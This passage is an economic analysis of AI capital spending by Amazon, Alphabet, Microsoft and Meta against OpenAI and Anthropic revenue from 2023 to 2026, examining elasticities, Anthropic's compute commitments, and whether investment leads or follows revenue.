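A bust might also come too late to matter for takeoff. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a lab's human researchers in 2027, while the drop in Wachter and Wachter's model comes in 2029. By then, automated research could have made AI valuable enough to justify the spending.

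But investors know that capability is rising, and they order capacity for the growth they expect. A slowdown can therefore cause a bust even if revenue never falls. Suppose companies build for revenue to quadruple in two years, and it only doubles. They then have twice the capacity they need, even though revenue grew 41% a year. If they stop buying chips while demand keeps growing at that rate and old chips wear out at 30% a year, the glut lasts about 13 months. That is short compared with busts in shipping, but chip makers would go more than a year without selling an AI chip, and labs would still owe the fixed payments in their compute contracts.

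## How AI capital spending moved with AI revenue from 2023 onward

How far AI investors might overshoot depends on what they respond to, and the spending boom since 2023 is the first large record of their behavior. AI revenue grew in every year of that record, so it provides more evidence about how investors enter a boom than about how they leave one.

### Spending and revenue by year

All figures in this table are in billions of dollars. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is annualized, meaning recent revenue is extrapolated to a full year.

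| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, capital expenditure | 53 | 83 | 131 | 220 |
| Alphabet, capital expenditure | 32 | 53 | 91 | up to 205 |
| Microsoft, capital expenditure | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 |
| Meta, capital expenditure | 28 | 39 | 72 | up to 145 |
| Four companies together | 154 | 251 | 412 | up to 740 |
| Nvidia, data-center revenue | 48 | 115 | 194 | year not over |
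| OpenAI, revenue at year-end | 2.0 | 5.5 | 21 | 50 (November) |
| Anthropic, revenue at year-end | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 80 (October) |
| Both labs together | 2.1 | 6.5 | 30 | 130 |

The capital expenditure figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the companies' own reports, and the 2026 plans come from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2025 figures run to January 2026. The labs' combined revenue up to 2025 is an estimate by You and Bye.

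Reports about OpenAI's latest revenue conflict. Parekh reported $70 billion for late November, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Using it reduces the two labs' total from the $150 billion used earlier to $130 billion.

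The table has no row for cloud companies' AI revenue because they disclose it only occasionally. Microsoft said in January 2025 that its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $13 billion a year, up 175% in twelve months, which implies a little under $5 billion at the end of 2023. Part of that revenue comes from OpenAI, which rents computing power from Microsoft.

### What the table leaves out and counts twice

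The table's four companies exclude SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI and plans to spend up to $88 billion in 2026, as well as Oracle, smaller cloud companies and every company in China. The table also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. MTN Consulting's *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25* found that technical infrastructure, not all of which is for AI, made up 61% of large internet companies' capital expenditure in the year to mid-2025, up from 55% a year earlier.

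The companies also define capital expenditure differently. Microsoft includes new finance leases (long-term rentals that work much like purchases), while Alphabet counts only cash payments. To make the figures comparable, Epoch AI adds cash purchases and new finance leases from the filings of these four companies and Oracle. Its measure leaves out operating leases, which are ordinary rentals.

Several rows include the same money. In the earlier example of a $100 marketplace sale, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and pays out $71 for fees and computing. If all of that goes to Amazon, which spends $40 of it on Nvidia chips, the three companies together report $211 of revenue, although the customer paid only $100. The $40 also appears in the table as Amazon's capital expenditure, so Nvidia's row overlaps heavily with the rows above it. But Nvidia also sells to many other buyers, and its row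 excludes the chips that Google designs for itself.

The labs' revenue figures aren't quite comparable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counted only its 20% share of such sales before 2026. If 47% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, as it did in 2025, OpenAI's old method would reduce $80 billion of Anthropic revenue to about $50 billion.

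Other companies also earn AI revenue. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* says these two labs earn more than half of the total, and You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion a year for all generative AI in June 2026. The money AI makes inside older products is harder to count. On an earnings call described by S&P Global (2026), Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the company's Gemini models with improving Search and YouTube. If those improvements bring in more advertising, some of the return on Alphabet's data centers is counted as advertising revenue.

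### Two measures that seem to disagree

Between 2023 and 2024, the four companies' spending rose 63%, from $154 billion to $251 billion, while the labs' revenue rose 210%, from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion. Dividing 63% by 210% gives an elasticity of spending with respect to revenue of 0.30.

The other measure is the added spending per added dollar of revenue. Over the same year, spending rose by $97 billion and revenue by $4.4 billion, or about $22 of added spending for each added dollar of revenue.

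| Change from the year before | Spending | Lab revenue | Elasticity | Elasticity from instantaneous rates | Added spending per added dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +63% | +210% | 0.30 | 0.43 | $22.00 |
| 2025 | +64% | +362% | 0.18 | 0.32 | $6.90 |
| 2026 | +80% | +333% | 0.24 | 0.40 | $3.30 |

(The column of instantaneous rates is more reliable for changes this large, because ordinary percentages exaggerate big increases.)

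By the first measure, investors look cautious, since their spending grew much more slowly than revenue. By the second they look reckless, since they spent many extra dollars for each extra dollar that came in. Both descriptions are accurate. The measures are linked by

added spending per added dollar = elasticity × (starting spending / starting revenue)

In 2023 the four companies spent 73 times the two labs' revenue. At that ratio, an elasticity of 0.30 implies about $22 of additional spending for each additional dollar of revenue. Revenue this small can triple and still be small relative to spending. As long as the elasticity stays below 1, the ratio of spending to revenue falls as revenue grows, and by 2026 the ratio was 5.7.

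Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had passed all of their added 2026 revenue to the four companies, it would have covered only about 30% of the increase in those companies' capital spending. The rest had to come from other AI revenue, older businesses, or investors and lenders.

Both measures depend on what counts as AI revenue or AI spending. If total AI revenue has always been twice what the two labs earn, the added-dollar figure for 2026 halves to about $1.60, but the elasticity stays the same. Excluding $100 billion a year of the companies' spending as unrelated to AI would raise the elasticity, as the next table shows, without changing the added-dollar figure.

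| Spending measure | Elasticity, 2024 | Elasticity, 2025 | Elasticity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital expenditure | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Minus $100 billion a year of other spending | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia's data-center revenue | 0.67 | 0.19 | not yet known |

By the last two measures, AI spending kept up with revenue much better in 2024, when companies were both increasing their budgets and shifting existing funds to AI.

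Annualized revenue also overstates what a fast-growing company collected over the year. The Information reported that OpenAI aimed for $13 billion in revenue in 2025. If it met that target, the two labs together took in about $17.6 billion that year, rather than the annualized $30 billion, and the four companies spent 23 times as much as the labs collected.

Capital spending has grown much more slowly than AI revenue but much faster than the cloud companies' operating cash flow, which paid for most of it. Epoch AI finds that cash capital expenditure at the same five companies grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023, while their operating cash flow grew 23% a year, which gives an elasticity of about 3.

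### Anthropic's quarterly accounts

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives more detail on one lab. These figures, in billions of dollars, are calculated from Sacra's *Anthropic*, which restates the filing, and from the 2025 totals in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
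| Fourth, 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | $1.45 |
| First, 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $0.72 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $0.58 |

In the first quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 132% and compute spending by 15%, so the elasticity of compute spending with respect to revenue was 0.11. The elasticity was 0.44 in the second quarter and 1.7 in the third, when compute spending rose faster than revenue. The company's sales seem to have grown faster than its capacity, which it then hurried to expand.

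Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than compute from its multi-year deals. Sacra puts this short-term compute at $5 billion, about half of its third-quarter total. Anthropic's compute therefore grew by less than the 78% increase in its compute spending.

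Anthropic appears to rent extra compute in response to sales it has already made, but to sign long-term contracts based on sales it expects. By early November, it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Payments average about $105 billion a year through the end of 2030. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

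Anthropic's contracts then shape other companies' spending. Dina lists commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, over seven to ten years. Google can cite its signed order as evidence of demand when it builds a data center to supply Anthropic. The order depends on Anthropic's forecast of its own sales, though it may look safer than a forecast. Google is also one of Anthropic's investors.

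### Why neither measure shows cause and effect

The elasticity of 0.3 is based on only three yearly changes, which is one reason it doesn't mean that 10% more AI revenue would lead companies to spend 3% more. Spending grew at a similar pace each year, so anything else that roughly quadrupled annually, as revenue did, would produce similar elasticities.

Comparing spending growth with revenue growth from a different year doesn't help much. If companies react to last year's revenue, the relevant ratio is spending growth in 2025 divided by revenue growth in 2024, which is 0.31. If they anticipate next year's revenue, it is spending growth in 2025 divided by revenue growth in 2026, which is 0.19. These numbers don't show which assumption is right.

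Spending also drives revenue. Axios wrote in April 2026 that even record capital expenditure wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter, estimated that the capacity to supply tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. A lab in this position earns more as soon as it gets more chips. If companies increased their spending by 70% every year regardless of revenue, and each data center earned the same return once it opened, revenue would eventually grow by 70% a year too. The elasticity would then be exactly 1, as if companies were basing their spending on revenue, even though the causation ran the other way.

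News about what AI can do affects both AI revenue and capital spending. Coding agents improved sharply late in 2025, which increased their sales and also gave cloud companies a reason to expect more customers later. The big spending plans announced a few months afterward could have been a response to the sales, the technology, or both. An analyst who looks only at sales and spending will attribute the whole effect to sales.

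Long lead times make the timing even harder to determine. Spending in 2026 includes payments for buildings and power equipment that companies ordered in 2024 or 2025, and some of it reflects higher chip prices. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of demand. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen 52% instead of 47%.

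### Better ways to measure the response

Epoch AI estimates its spending trends by regressing spending on time, not on AI revenue. For the five companies, it fits an exponential curve to quarterly capital expenditure from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 and finds growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66 to 78%. The narrow interval means that spending stayed close to the curve, but it doesn't show what would have happened if AI revenue had been lower. A Brookings Institution study summarized in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026) covers the physical size of the buildout and the risks of financing it, not how spending responds to revenue.

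A better test would use surprises. Let F be the revenue a company forecast for a quarter and R the revenue it actually earned. An economist could then estimate

percentage change in planned spending = a + b × (R − F) / F

where a is how much plans would have changed anyway and b is the response to unexpectedly good or bad results. OpenAI's latest quarter is running nearly 20% below its internal projections. If b were 0.5, a shortfall of that size would cut its planned spending by 10 percentage points compared with what it would otherwise have been.

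This would need internal forecasts and order dates for dozens of quarters across several companies, and labs rarely publish either. Epoch AI collects much of the public data on AI companies from press reports and warns that no single figure in it is completely reliable.

Even a revenue surprise can come from better technology, which would affect investment plans directly. To separate the effect of revenue from that of expectations, an economist would need revenue to change for a reason unrelated to AI's prospects. For example, late delivery of an electrical transformer might delay a data center by six months, lowering one company's sales without making AI any less promising. If that company then orders less than its rivals do, it is responding to money already earned. If its orders don't change, its expectations matter more. A long list of such delays, matched to each company's later orders,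 would provide better evidence than many more years of annual totals.

### Did spending lead revenue or follow it?

Although the totals can't measure the response to revenue, they can still count against particular rules. The three investment rules make different predictions.

| Rule | Ratio of spending to AI revenue | Path of spending | After a weak quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to revenue | Constant | Rises and falls with revenue | Spending slows |
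| Threshold | Free to change | Growth rate switches once | No effect |
| Planner with perfect foresight | Very high, then falling | Immediate jump | Never surprised |

Large-scale AI spending began before large-scale AI revenue. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $4.3 billion in the quarter to April 2023 and $10.3 billion in the next. In that second quarter, companies bought about ten times as much from Nvidia as OpenAI was earning in a year. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and GPT-4 had been out for a few months. Buyers had seen what the technology could do and how people rushed to use it, but they had very little revenue to judge by.

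Company statements since then mix evidence of demand with expectations. In July 2024, Pichai said that for Alphabet the risk of investing too little was far greater than the risk of investing too much. In February 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company has to buy chips and data centers before it can earn money from them, but doesn't buy them without significant signs of demand. Under Jassy's rule, investment responds to signs such as orders and waiting lists, which are firmer than a forecast but aren't yet revenue.

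The timing of the 2026 plans is more informative than the yearly totals. Angelo (2026) reported in early February that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion that year, Alphabet nearly $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion, for a total of $520 billion. Microsoft's plan at that point isn't directly comparable. By late October, the same three companies expected to spend up to $570 billion. They had spent $294 billion in 2025, so they had announced 82% of the planned increase by early February. At the start of the year, the two labs' revenue was running at $30 billion a year, less than a quarter of its rate by the autumn.

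In 2025 the companies changed their spending plans more during the year. Early that year, Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta up to $65 billion. Together, these planned increases over 2024 were 55% of the increase the companies eventually made.

| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending the year before | 175 | 294 |
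| Plan in early February | 240 | 520 |
| Final figure or latest plan | 294 | 570 |
| Raised during the year | 54 | 50 |
| Growth in the labs' annualized revenue that year | 24 | 100 |

The companies raised their plans by about the same amount in both years, even though the labs' revenue grew four times as much in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that current revenue determines their spending. A chip shortage could also explain the pattern, since companies that wanted to spend more in 2026 may have been unable to buy more chips.

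The proportional rule fits these figures poorly, at least if "revenue" means the labs' revenue. It predicts a constant ratio of spending to revenue, but the actual ratio fell from 73 to 5.7. In GATE, the planner's spending starts far above revenue, and revenue later catches up, as happened here. But the planner would have invested $25 trillion in 2025, about 60 times what real investors spent.

### One turning point, then a steady climb

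Paasa (2026) puts the five companies' capital expenditure at $162 billion in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025. Working back from 2025 at Epoch AI's growth rate of 72% a year gives annualized spending of about $150 billion in mid-2023, roughly the same as the 2022 total. Spending was therefore flat until about mid-2023, then grew quickly at a fairly constant rate.

Davidson's threshold rule produces a single switch from slow to fast growth. That pattern has held up better than his numbers. He set the trigger much too high and the later growth rate much too low, at 22% against an actual instantaneous rate of 54%.

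Nvidia's data-center sales, however, more than doubled in one quarter while the companies' total capital expenditure barely changed, because they bought AI chips partly by cutting other spending. This jump in chip purchases was the most abrupt change in the whole period, and the Full Takeoff Model has nothing like it.

Since then, spending has hardly reacted to short-term swings in revenue. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. During that quarter, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion to about $55 billion, which hardly anyone had predicted. Even so, the five companies spent $156.1 billion, close to the projection, because companies mostly spend a quarter paying for what they have already ordered.

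Spending growth was less steady in the rest of 2026. Estimates for the year rose from more than $630 billion in February to about $700 billion in April, according to Goldman (2026), and to as much as $740 billion in October. An 80% increase for the year would mean that growth rose above its earlier trend after the burst of revenue from coding agents. This is consistent with companies responding to revenue after a delay, but the improvement in the agents themselves could have had the same effect.

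### Responses to good and bad results

The cloud companies have kept up their capital spending even as they run short of cash. In the year to September 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together still had $209 billion of free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. By the third quarter of 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, only Microsoft's free cash flow was positive. Epoch AI had projected from trends that Alphabet's would turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, so both turned negative well before projected.

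At that point the companies looked for outside money, whereas a company that could invest only its earnings would have had to slow down. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, about 40% of its planned spending for 2026, and that Amazon sold bonds. This suggests that the companies were investing based on expected returns and had enough credit to do so.

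Lenders have been quicker to react. According to Parekh, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June 2026 and only $23 billion in September. He describes credit tightening for Oracle, the investment company SoftBank and "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. One data-center executive told the Financial Times that financing a data center had become much harder. Debt sales vary a lot from month to month, so two months don't establish a trend. But the difference between borrowers is plausible, because a neocloud can't draw on profits from advertising or online shopping while it waits for AI revenue.

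Shareholders have also objected. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value on October 30, which Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes partly to the scale of AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Bank analysts had earlier forecast that AI capital expenditure would reach $1 trillion in 2027. That would be an increase of about 21% from the $828 billion that the four companies and SpaceX plan for 2026, far below recent growth, although the banks may be counting a different group of companies.

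Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it returned to an operating loss. It still signed new contracts after the third quarter ended, which its filing includes in its $895 billion of commitments. This is only a mild test of whether slower growth reduces investment, because a company whose revenue grew 47% in three months has little reason to cut back.

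OpenAI may provide a harder test. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. The news came out on December 4, too late to affect much of the year's spending. If revenue stays flat, OpenAI's next orders will show whether it follows its stated policy of committing capital in stages as demand appears.

Contracts will delay any cut in spending. Dina reports that Anthropic expected to spend $518 billion with six partners, and that about 80% of this either can't be cancelled or must be paid whether or not Anthropic uses the compute. If demand fell, Anthropic could stop renting short-term compute within months, but most of its long-term spending would continue for years.
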